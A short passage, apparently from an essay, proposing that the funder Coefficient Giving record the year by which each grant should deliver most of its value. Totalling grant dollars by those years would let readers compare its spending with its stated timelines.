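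Coefficient Giving could answer most of this question itself. Its staff already attach dated forecasts to many grants, though few of those dates have been more than four years away. If they also recorded the year by which they expect each grant to have delivered most of its value, anyone could total the grant dollars for each year and compare the results with the funder's stated timelines.
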